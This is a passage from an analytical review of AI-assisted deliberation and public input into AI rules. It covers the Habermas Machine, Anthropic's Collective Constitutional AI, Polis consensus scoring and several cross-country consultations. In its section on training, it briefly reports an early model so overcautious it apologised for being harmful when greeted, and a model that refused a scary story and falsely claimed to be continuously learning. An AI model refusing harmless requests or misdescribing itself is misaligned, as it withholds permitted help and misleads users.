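About 77% of the discussions in the main samples began with members on different sides. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of these discussions, and the initial minority grew in 20 to 26%. On balance, people moved towards the majority.

The statements moved the other way, with the minority's weight in the text rising from 0.29 to 0.36 after the critiques. To calculate these weights, the researchers placed the opinions and the statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then worked out which mixture of majority and minority opinions would fall at the same point as the statement. If the majority's opinions were at 1 and the minority's at 0, for example, a statement at 0.64 would give the minority a weight of 0.36. The measure is rough, because an opinion's position on the line had a correlation of only 0.64 with its author's rating.

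Tessler and colleagues think the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision makes concessions to the minority. The minority therefore gained influence over the wording while its members moved, on average, towards the majority's position. People may find it easier to accept that position after seeing their objection acknowledged in the statement. If so, the concessions helped change their views. Researchers could test this by giving some groups revised statements that ignore the minority's critiques, then comparing how far minority members move in those groups and the others.

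### Learning, conformity or averaging

A group can move towards its majority through averaging alone. Suppose four people answer 7 and one answers 3, so the average is 6.2. If everyone moves halfway to the average and rounds to a whole number, the four stay at 7 and the fifth goes to 5. All five are now on the same side, and only the dissenter appears to have moved, although everyone followed the same rule and nobody heard a new argument. But people in the comparison groups could also see where the others stood, and they didn't move this way. Averaging could explain the result only if a single statement makes the middle of the group much easier to see than several separate opinions do.

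Conformity is harder to rule out. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way, and found no such relationship. They also write in their 2026 essay that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Participants never met, which removes some of the usual pressure to fit in. These are good reasons to doubt that people just followed the lean of the text. But checking the effect of that lean would miss a weaker kind of conformity, in which any text presented as the group's view makes dissenters less sure of themselves.

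If participants were learning, they should be able to name a fact or reason that changed their minds. They often said they had learned about the issue and about other viewpoints, but such reports are weak evidence of learning. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, people felt they had learned about work policy from an interviewer who gave them no information. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if the opinions it receives are ill-informed, its statement may be too.

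The virtual citizens' assembly is a better test. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen partly by lot to resemble the population, that discusses public questions. In April and May 2023, the team's 200 participants met online for an hour a week for three weeks. They heard no experts and had no fact-finding stage. Group agreement rose, as it had in the other samples.

Every group in the assembly discussed the same nine questions. If people only conform to the majority in their small group, groups that start on opposite sides should move in opposite directions, but if people respond to the merits of the arguments, the groups should tend to move the same way.

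Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that participants' views moved in a common direction on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75% of participants, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51%. There was weaker evidence that support rose for encouraging national pride (42 to 57%), raising the minimum wage (77 to 85%) and reaching net zero emissions (75 to 80%). Views on Brexit didn't change.

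The results on asylum and national pride are the most informative because fewer than half of the participants supported each position at first. Conformity to an existing majority therefore can't easily explain why support for both grew, although we would need to know how many participants began neutral to be sure. The team did not plan this analysis in advance, and with nine questions, one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance.

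Groups could also have moved in the same direction because the AI favoured one side. To test for this, the researchers measured how often the AI's statements fell on the "agree" side of a group's median opinion, and whether more people moved to "agree" when this happened more often. The estimated effect was 0.11, with a margin of error from about −0.04 to 0.26, and was not statistically significant. The test found no clear bias but does not rule out a moderate one, so the paper's summary is too confident when it says that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". The test also measured only which side a statement leaned towards, so it could not detect whether the AI gave stronger reasons for one side in an otherwise balanced statement.

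### A deliberative poll and its follow-up

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments gave their second ratings at the end of a session that lasted about an hour, and Tessler and colleagues report no later follow-up. The assembly met for three consecutive weeks, which would have made a follow-up easy, but each session covered new questions.

Deliberative polls run by people give some idea of what a follow-up might find. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such poll, America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Participants read briefing materials vetted by experts from opposing sides, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts. A control group of 844 people answered the same poll questions but did not attend.

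The organisers did not ask for a group statement or a show of hands, so that nobody would feel pressured to agree with the others. Everyone answered a confidential questionnaire at the beginning and the end, rating 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. Republicans and Democrats were sharply opposed on 26 of them at the start.

One proposal was to reduce the number of refugees who may resettle in the United States. Republican support fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. Both parties moved against the proposal, but Republicans moved further, so the gap between the average ratings shrank from 3.75 points to 2.33. The group agreement index can't provide this kind of evidence. On the Green New Deal, however, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, the gap rose from 4.59 to 4.98, a change small enough to be chance. Overall, the parties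 moved closer on 20 of the 26 proposals, while the control group hardly changed.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, went back to the participants ten months later. They combined the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average scores were:

| Issue | Before | Right after | Ten months later |
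|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

On immigration, less than a third of the original shift remained. Health care was the exception, but the initial shift there was small. The long-term effects appear to vanish when compared with changes in the control group over the same period. These are averages for all participants, so they don't directly measure the gap between the parties. But right after the weekend, conservatives in the broad middle of the scale had moved left and liberals had moved right, and ten months later both groups had moved much of the way back.

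Although most of the participants' new policy opinions faded, they followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their own political opinions worth listening to. A year after the event, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Participants had started out slightly less conservative than the control group, which probably explains part of this difference. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the rest to a "civic awakening", meaning that the weekend made people more engaged citizens.

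Fishkin and colleagues don't think this fading undermines deliberative polls, because the polls are meant to show what people think when the arguments are fresh, before they return to their usual friends and news sources. On that view, participants went back to their old opinions because they forgot the other side's case rather than because they reconsidered it. But the same pattern would appear if the weekend's atmosphere, rather than the arguments, had changed their minds. Researchers could ask participants ten months later to state the arguments that had moved them. Those who remember the arguments but now reject them have reconsidered, while those who can't recall them probably went back to their old opinions because they forgot.

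If views changed by three days of discussion mostly revert, those changed by 15 minutes with the Habermas Machine may well revert too. The comparison is imperfect, because the poll's participants went home to a bitter presidential campaign. The poll was also a single event, so we can't tell from it how long such changes usually last.

Fishkin and colleagues note that when the parts of the process were tested separately in earlier deliberative polls, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. In the Habermas Machine study, people who only read others' opinions did not converge. To change their views, participants seem to need something that makes them work through the other side's reasons, such as a conversation or a text that tries to reconcile both sides.

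Deliberative polls could also help to show whether people are learning from the Habermas Machine or deferring to it. If they are learning, their views should move in roughly the same direction as those of participants in a deliberative poll on the same question. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* presents a benchmark built on a similar idea, which uses deliberative polling as the standard for judging an AI system's influence on people's views.

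### What critics think mediation leaves out

Cohen and Kugelberg's concern about the machine's apparent objectivity applies to opinion change as well as to ratings. According to MINT Lab, they call for research into how this apparent objectivity shapes outcomes. Some participants may change their view because they trust the system, without weighing the reasons in its text. Participants' views moved similarly after they read human mediators' winning statements, which is weak evidence against this explanation, but only if participants could tell which statements came from a person.

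Other critics question the aim. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has doubts about the kind of agreement a consensus generator would produce. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe reads Habermas as saying that people who argue honestly must be open to agreeing but haven't failed if they end up disagreeing.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that because the machine always returns a group statement, a group can't conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. He also objects that the system treats preferences as given and tries to satisfy them, when deliberation should give people room to reflect on what their preferences ought to be. This second objection accurately describes how the machine picks statements, by predicted agreement, but it fits the results less well,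 since some participants did revise their positions.

In a 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues partly answer the charge that the system has to force an agreement. They argue that a group statement that records a disagreement can give members an agenda for their next discussion. They also describe the machine's texts as proposals that people can criticise or reject, rather than binding decisions.

Tessler and colleagues have a less complete answer to another of Palomo Hernández's objections, that participants never have to defend their views to someone who rejects them. They reply that privacy protects people from social pressure and may make them more candid, but concede that it also removes much of what builds trust, empathy and reciprocity. They leave open whether a proposal needs these to win lasting acceptance.

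A critique in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, points out that the study did not measure how participants' attitudes towards each other changed. *America in One Room* did measure this, and a summary by NORC, the research organisation that recruited its participants, reports that Democrats' positive feelings towards Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14. Those feelings also largely reverted within ten months, so talking face to face doesn't guarantee a lasting effect either.

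The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly that deliberative approaches tend to ignore the organised factions that compete for political power. The outcome of the Habermas Machine experiments had no real consequences, so participants had little reason to misstate their opinions. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that with real stakes, people who learn how the system works might exaggerate their views to pull the statement their way. That would also distort the measurement of opinion change, because a participant who overstated her position at the start and answered honestly at the end would seem to have moved towards the others without changing her mind.

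## Public votes turned into a constitution

Collective Constitutional AI asked about a thousand Americans to propose short rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's. To find agreement, researchers kept the rules that people with different opinions supported, whereas the Habermas Machine writes a new text for each small group. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, ran the exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's existing constitution, and the company wanted to see what the public would choose instead.

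### From an invitation to 275 statements

The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news articles about it. In pilots without this filter, people had sent in confused or off-topic text. The filtered participants probably knew and cared more about AI than most Americans did. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter wouldn't skew the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but many people who have heard of a product never discuss it or read about it.

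Participants voted on Polis. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind the platform, explains in its introduction, *Polis*, that participants write statements of under 140 characters and the software sends these semi-randomly to others, who click agree, disagree or pass. Here, they had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

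The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to give the first voters something to vote on and to give participants examples of usable rules. Seven of them, including a rule against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty, drew on Anthropic's constitution. The researchers labelled eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, including statements about free speech, marginalised communities and support for democracy.

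Huang and colleagues think the seed statements are unlikely to have made much difference, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. Comparing the seeds with the final constitution suggests a modest effect. Nine seeds reached the 75-principle constitution, alone or merged with similar public statements, and five of those nine drew on Anthropic's principles. Participants would surely have proposed some of the same rules anyway, such as being as helpful as possible.

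The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions. It removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and 275 remained. It also removed requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. One rejected proposal would have kept people with criminal records from using AI. This proposal concerns who may use a chatbot rather than how it should behave, but people might disagree sharply about it. Huang and colleagues don't report how many statements the moderators removed for each reason, so we can't tell how much disagreement was removed.

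### Group-aware consensus

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted. It uses principal component analysis to place each person on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together, and then uses the k-means algorithm to divide the map into groups. Here it produced two groups. Because Polis used only votes, the groups needn't match political parties or other familiar divisions.

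Huang and colleagues then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, introduced to identify statements with support in every group. For a statement s and two groups, the formula is:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Each probability is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement, which is roughly the share of the group's votes on it that are "agree". *Group Informed Consensus*, from the platform's makers at the Computational Democracy Project, recommends adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes, so that a statement with only three votes, all in favour, gets 4/5 instead of a perfect score.

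The lowest score that earned a place in the constitution was 0.723. These invented examples show what that requires:

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | Just about reaches the cut-off |
| 99% | 75% | 0.743 | Included |
| 95% | 50% | 0.475 | Excluded |
| 5% | 5% | 0.003 | Excluded |

The score protects small groups from large ones. Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100. If 95% of A and 50% of B support a statement, the statement still fails, even though 905 of the 1,000 people agree with it.

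The last row of the table shows that when nearly everyone rejects a statement, its score is close to zero even though the two groups agree. For example, participants gave little support to "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister". Most of them may have agreed that an AI should not be a minister, but the procedure had no way to turn a rejected statement into the opposite rule.

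The score also depends on how many groups the algorithm finds. A statement with 85% support in each of two groups just about reaches the cut-off. If the algorithm found four groups, each with 85% support, the statement would score 0.52 and fail, although the same number of people agree with it.

Small differences in score are also unreliable. The 275 statements received an average of at most 139 votes each, or about 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. With that many votes, a statement that scores 0.72 could plausibly have a true score between 0.62 and 0.82. A different sample could therefore have put many of the statements near the cut-off on the other side of it.

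### Ninety-five ideas, merged and reworded

Huang and colleagues set the cut-off score by length, because the formula doesn't specify one. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the 58 principles of Anthropic's constitution, then worked down the ranking of public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted a similar length because they knew Anthropic's training method worked with a constitution of that size. If the public had been more divided, the same rule would have produced an equally long constitution with a lower cut-off.

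Three people then merged similar statements, for example reducing ten about objectivity and bias to four. Merging prevented an idea from gaining weight just because several people had submitted it. Huang and colleagues aren't sure this was the right choice, because keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. Anthropic's own constitution contains a lot of repetition, including six uses of the word "harmless".

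Finally, the researchers reworded the statements as training instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Each principle has to be a comparison because, in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model reads two possible responses to the same message and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a preference model, which scores responses while the chatbot is learning.

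Participants had often voted for statements that were stricter than the instructions based on them. One seed statement was that the AI should never provide information unless it is very confident that the information is valid. The instruction based on it is to prefer whichever response is less likely to break that rule, even if both do. Nobody voted on the merged and reworded principles, or on the constitution as a whole. The average participant had seen at most about one in seven of the 275 statements.

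### What the votes show about opinion

Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarization index for each statement, which compares the shares of all participants who agreed and disagreed:

polarization index = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The index is 0 if everyone votes the same way and 1 if agreement and disagreement are equal. The median was 0.25, which would result if 85% agreed, 10% disagreed and 5% passed. An adjusted version, which multiplies the index by the share of votes that were not passes, had a median of 0.23.

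The index doesn't account for opinion groups. If 90% of participants agree with a statement and the other 10% all disagree, the index is only 0.2, even if those 10% are an entire opinion group and the group-aware consensus is therefore 0. A low index is stronger evidence of agreement when the group-aware consensus is high, and for most statements it was fairly high. Across all 275 statements, the group-aware consensus averaged 0.64, with a median of 0.70 and a range from 0.04 to 0.96. A statement scores 0.70 if about 84% of each group agrees with it.

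These figures include the statements that failed the cut-off, so they are evidence that participants mostly agreed about the statements they saw. But people voted without discussion or a second vote, so the figures describe existing opinion and can't show convergence. Some votes may also have influenced others. *Criticisms of the Methodology*, by the Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, says that participants may see full or partial results while taking part, and that observers have reasonably asked whether the platform surveys opinion or develops consensus. Many of the statements were also too general for anyone to object to.

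Agreement within the constitution is much weaker evidence, because the researchers included only statements with high scores. The median statement scored below the cut-off, so they left out more than half of the 275.

A filter like this finds agreement even where there is very little. Suppose each group's support for each statement were random, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100% and independent of the other group's. The chance that a statement scores above a cut-off t would be 1 − t + t ln t, or about 4% for a cut-off of 0.723. About 12 of the 275 statements would pass, and anyone who read only those would think the groups agreed about everything.

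The excluded statements show more clearly where people disagreed. One seed statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights. Another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution has no rule on which should come first. The chatbot will still have to favour one side at times, for example when a user asks whether a town should force residents to leave before a flood.

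None of the eight seed statements labelled as potentially controversial reached the constitution, compared with nine of the other 13. The only closely related statement that did came from the public, and it opposed misinformation and also mentioned conspiracy theories. The filter worked as intended, but a reader of the constitution would not learn that participants had considered these questions.

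Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI development "could potentially transcend partisan divides". Their evidence isn't enough to support this, because they didn't balance the sample by party and, for privacy and ethical reasons, didn't compare votes across demographic groups.

The constitution also has no rule for conflicts between its principles. One principle favours responses that follow the conversation "without filter", and another favours the response that is "least scary". A participant could sincerely vote for both. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and write that these trade-offs will need much more human input.

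### How the public constitution changed the model

The researchers estimated that the two constitutions overlap by about 50% in concepts. They tagged each principle with a one- or two-word summary and compared the tags. This required judgment, such as deciding whether a rule against sexual harassment matched a broader rule against harassing responses. Anthropic describes the public's principles as largely self-generated. It says they put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and focus more on what the AI should do than on what it should avoid.

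Some of the differences reflect participants' choices. They could vote for a seed telling the AI not to act as if it were giving official professional advice, and for another about respecting non-Western perspectives. Neither seed reached the public constitution, while Anthropic's constitution has three principles on the first concern and four about non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The public and the company therefore had different priorities, although a sample from outside the United States might have voted differently on the second seed.

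Anthropic trained two small models in the same way except for the constitution, so any difference between them should come from the principles. Their scores were very close:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on many academic subjects (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

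Elo ratings are calculated from comparisons between pairs of models. A 22-point gap means people would pick the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues found the gap only just statistically significant, and the difference in helpfulness could easily be due to chance.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test that measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out important information. It improved especially on disability, perhaps because the public had asked for accessibility.

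The public model's answers to political survey questions also resembled Americans' answers slightly less, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. The likely reason is that the model declined to give an opinion more often, which fits the participants' request for an impartial chatbot.

The models' replies to individual questions differed more noticeably. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model replied that it had no view. The public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, but the other model told one. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model falsely replied that it was continuously learning. One of its principles favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement",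 so it had learned to make this claim. The researchers wrote many of these questions to bring out differences, so the replies don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

The experiment may have understated the effect of the public constitution. The researchers used the same database of user messages to train both models, which they later called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles had little to do with those messages. A principle about accessibility, for example, can't affect a model's training much if neither of the two responses being compared has anything to do with accessibility.

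Training also required decisions that the public hadn't made. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for having been inappropriate and harmful. The developers fixed this by giving harmlessness less weight. Participants had voted for a chatbot that was both helpful and harmless, but Anthropic's staff decided how much each should count. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether the finished model behaved as they had hoped.

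### A set of statements instead of one consensus

Another way to summarise public opinion is to report the main positions and how many people hold each. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a procedure that turns people's written opinions into a slate, a small set of statements that may contradict one another. Each statement represents an equal share of the participants, so a position held by three fifths of them should get about three out of five statements.

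Like the Habermas Machine, the procedure uses AI to write statements and predict how people would rate them, but it writes each statement for people who already think alike. To produce five statements for 100 participants, it searches for a statement that 20 of them would rate highly, assigns those 20 to it, and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

If the AI did both jobs perfectly, the slate would satisfy a condition that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. In this example, the condition rules out any group of 20 or more people who would all rate the same alternative statement at or above a certain level but their assigned statements below it. The slate would therefore have to represent a strong view shared by a fifth of the participants, even if everyone else disliked that view.

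Fish and colleagues count only how well each person's assigned statement represents them, because adding up satisfaction across the slate would favour vague statements. Suppose a slate of two statements has to represent Ann and Bob. Each rates their own specific statement 3 and the other's 0, and both rate two bland statements 2. If ratings are added up, each person gets 4 points from the bland pair and only 3 from the specific pair. If only the assigned statement counts, each gets 2 from the bland pair and 3 from the specific pair, so the specific pair wins. Group-aware consensus would favour the bland pair here, since Ann and Bob reject each other's specific statements.

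Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on abortion in August 2024. They collected detailed opinions from 100 US residents and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce five statements. Three similar statements supported legal abortion, one supported making it illegal in most cases, and one supported allowing it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life and called for better education. The researchers then showed the statements to 100 new people and assigned 20 of them to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating.

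Of these 100 people, 84 felt their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels. Only one felt less than "well" represented. The average rating was 5.31 on a scale from 0 to 6.

This is a good result, but matching people to their best available statement raises ratings by itself. When the researchers used a single request to GPT-4o to write five representative statements from the same opinions, 78 people chose one of the top two levels, and the average rating was 5.15. The full procedure therefore did only slightly better. Its main advantage is that it is designed to meet a defined standard of representation, which researchers can check against people's ratings.

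The 84% is also very different from a high group-aware consensus, because people were endorsing different statements. The average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74. The 20 people assigned to the statement against abortion were very critical of the three in favour of it. A filter like the one for Anthropic's constitution would probably have removed all four abortion statements, and the rest would have made it look as if Americans largely agree about abortion.

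A chatbot can't follow a slate of contradictory rules, so this method could not replace the vote on a constitution. But Anthropic could have published a slate alongside the public constitution to show which disagreements the filter had removed and roughly how many people were on each side.

In a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine people in ten hold one view, that view gets nine tenths of the words. They tested their system on reviews of medicines and on comments from a Polis consultation about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. For Bowling Green, the system's slate of statements scored 3.54 out of 6, compared with 3.06 for the best of four simpler methods.

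GPT-4o produced those scores by estimating what each participant would have thought. To keep the test fair, the researchers used different instructions for scoring than for building the slates, but the two sets of instructions gave only weakly correlated estimates. At least one set must therefore predict people's opinions poorly. The abortion trial, in which people themselves rated the statements, is better evidence that a slate can represent them.

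## Consultations across countries and between opposed groups

The participants in the moral graph and public constitution experiments were Americans, and those in the Habermas Machine experiments were people in the UK. Participants in each experiment disagreed about politics, but they lived in the same country and had little at stake. Other consultations have recruited people in dozens of countries, or on both sides of a war, and most also report wide agreement. What that agreement means depends on who took part, whether they could speak freely or had to respond to a text, and what happened to the statements that divided them.

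### Keeping the statements that every group supports

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes how a team asked Americans in 2023 to help write three policies for AI assistants, on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. For each policy, 250 or 300 people read about the issue, answered open questions in their own words and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could read hundreds of answers, so software estimated the votes that people hadn't cast. The team then ranked the answers by max-min agreement, which is the level of support in whichever group likes an answer least:

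max-min agreement = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Here a₁ is the share of the first group that agrees, a₂ the share of the second, and so on. If 90% of Democrats, 80% of independents and 60% of Republicans agree with an answer, it scores 60%. Adding groups with the same level of support doesn't lower max-min agreement, but it does lower group-aware consensus, the score behind the public constitution.

GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked answers into 30 to 40 clauses for a typical policy, and the team chose 7 to 15. Experts suggested revisions, a second sample commented, and a third sample of 1,000 people voted. Overall support for the three policies ranged from 75% to 81%. Support among Democrats and Republicans was 78% and 74% for the medical policy, 85% and 77% for the policy on wars, and 87% and 72% for the vaccine policy.

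The clauses came from answers that the team had picked for their support in every group, so broad support for the finished policies is to be expected. The 15-point gap on vaccines is more informative because it remained despite this selection. Support was also lower where the vaccine policy came closest to the dispute. While 94% wanted the AI always to suggest seeing a medical professional, only 64% supported the clause telling it to offer a range of evidence, without claiming a definitive answer, when medical experts disagree.

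The open answers had differed. In one dialogue with 273 people about disputed vaccine questions, an estimated 55% agreed that the AI should rely heavily on sources like the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an estimated 55% agreed that it should avoid the topic altogether. An assistant can't do both, but these estimates imply that at least a tenth of the participants agreed with both.

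The samples were less varied than the census targets suggest. Only 7% of participants were Hispanic, compared with 19% of Americans, and participants overall were more excited about AI than the general public.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run the vote on the public constitution, later asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what counts as political bias in an AI system. *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of its work in 2025, reports 107 evaluation criteria and "over 70% consensus across political groups". The review doesn't explain whether the 70% refers to people or criteria, or whether a criterion needed support from every group to be kept.

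### Peacebuilders during a war

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used a version of the 2023 method during the war in Gaza. Between April and July 2024, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders. They treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three sides with equal influence, regardless of their size.

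Each side first held its own dialogue, with about 100 people in all, and then about 120 people joined a shared one. They answered open questions anonymously in their own languages. A GPT-4 model condensed the answers that had support on every side into short statements, which Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked. Participants then voted on all the statements, and this final vote used no estimates.

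Five demands to world leaders each had at least 90% support on every side. Participants also ranked five messages to people in the region:

| Message (shortened) | Lowest support on any side | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
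| Recognise both peoples' right of self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

The message with the least support came second in the ranking, and the one with the most came fourth. If the organisers had required 90% support on every side, they would have dropped the message about occupation, which many participants cared about more than the safer messages.

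Konya and colleagues warn that searching for agreement favours bland or abstract statements, and "promote human dignity" fits that description. The top demand to world leaders was more specific, calling for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, and anyone can check whether these have happened. Because it combined two demands, people who cared mainly about one could support both, as in an ordinary negotiation. It was a good opening for the joint letter the network wanted to send, but people could support it without changing their priorities.

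Participants also didn't all vote on exactly the same wording. The English and Arabic versions of the message about occupation "demand" its end, while the Hebrew version uses a milder verb, closer to "call for". Native speakers had reviewed the translations, and such small differences are hard to avoid, but they can make a statement easier for one side to accept.

The separate dialogues show more about what divided people. Each side listed "red lines", meaning what it would not do itself and what it would not accept from the other side. Some of one side's demands closely matched the other's commitments. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had already ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. But the Palestinians also would not accept support for the war or the belief that the Israeli army is moral. The nearest Israeli red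 line was a commitment not to harm Palestinian civilians, which a person can hold while still thinking the army is moral.

A small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders seems to have learned something while reviewing the Israeli red line against justifying the attack of October 7, 2023. There was strong concern that the red line would stop people from discussing why the attack happened. The group worked out that it ruled out "justifying" the attack, which meant claiming it was morally right, but not "explaining" it, which meant analysing its causes. This cleared up a confusion that people on both sides could recognise, which is close to what Taylor asks of a real gain. But it came out of a conversation among a few people, and no vote measured it.

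All the participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered, so they had already chosen to cooperate. Konya and colleagues say the results don't represent Israelis and Palestinians in general. People who refuse to talk to the other side would be a much harder test. To protect the peace work, the team published only a selection of results and no figures for individual sides, so readers can't tell which side gave the 84% or how many other statements failed.

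### Choosing between prepared answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey that gave participants finished answers to rank, rather than the blank box used in the Konya studies. OpenAI wanted to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four model-written responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and on average people agreed with it about 80% of the time.

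This is agreement between each participant and a model, not among participants. Suppose two people compare the same 100 pairs of responses, and each agrees with the model on 80. If their 20 disagreements with the model fall on different pairs, they disagree with each other on 40. The model was also trained on human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

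Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI focused on preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. It then decided internally which changes to adopt, without asking participants about the final proposals. Everyone who took part had to read English, which excluded most people in several of the countries.

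In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to study the reasons behind the rankings. Participants had rated six suggested criteria for each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After removing unusable entries, the team released about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, along with a shorter version that keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict with each other.

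One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. In the full list, participants on average favoured both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral tone that doesn't scold. The short list contains neither, so anyone who read only that list would miss the disagreement about whether a chatbot should moralise.

The short lists can also include criteria that favor one side of a dispute. Another prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four criteria on its short list is that the AI should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would object to that. A high average rating is enough for a criterion to qualify, even if some participants strongly oppose it. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short lists often reflect the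 dominant views in their sample.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new responses to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries. When two responses had different scores, participants chose the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, in about 75% of comparisons. Averages hide individual disagreement. If six people in ten prefer response A, a method that picks A matches the crowd's preference but not that of the other four people. They conclude that people's views on some prompts are irreconcilable and that any single score imposes a compromise.

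### Differences between regions

Global Dialogues, a series run by the Collective Intelligence Project, covers many more countries. Its first pilot asked 1,200 people forty questions, across 68 countries and 8 languages. The organisation's *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds in 2025, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, but the organisation's review of the year reports six rounds and more than 10,000 people. A round of 1,000 people in 70 countries averages 14 per country, enough to compare regions but not countries.

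These were mostly questions about attitudes, and an answer didn't need broad support to be reported, so any agreement didn't come from selecting popular answers. In the sixth round, described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten people preferred AI systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if that makes them slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a human to step in when the AI makes a mistake.

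People were more divided about whom to trust. In Asia, about one in three generally trusted AI companies, and confidence in government was lower than that. Europeans tended to trust public institutions more than AI companies. Opinion was also split on companionship. Over the year, 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, but only 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable.

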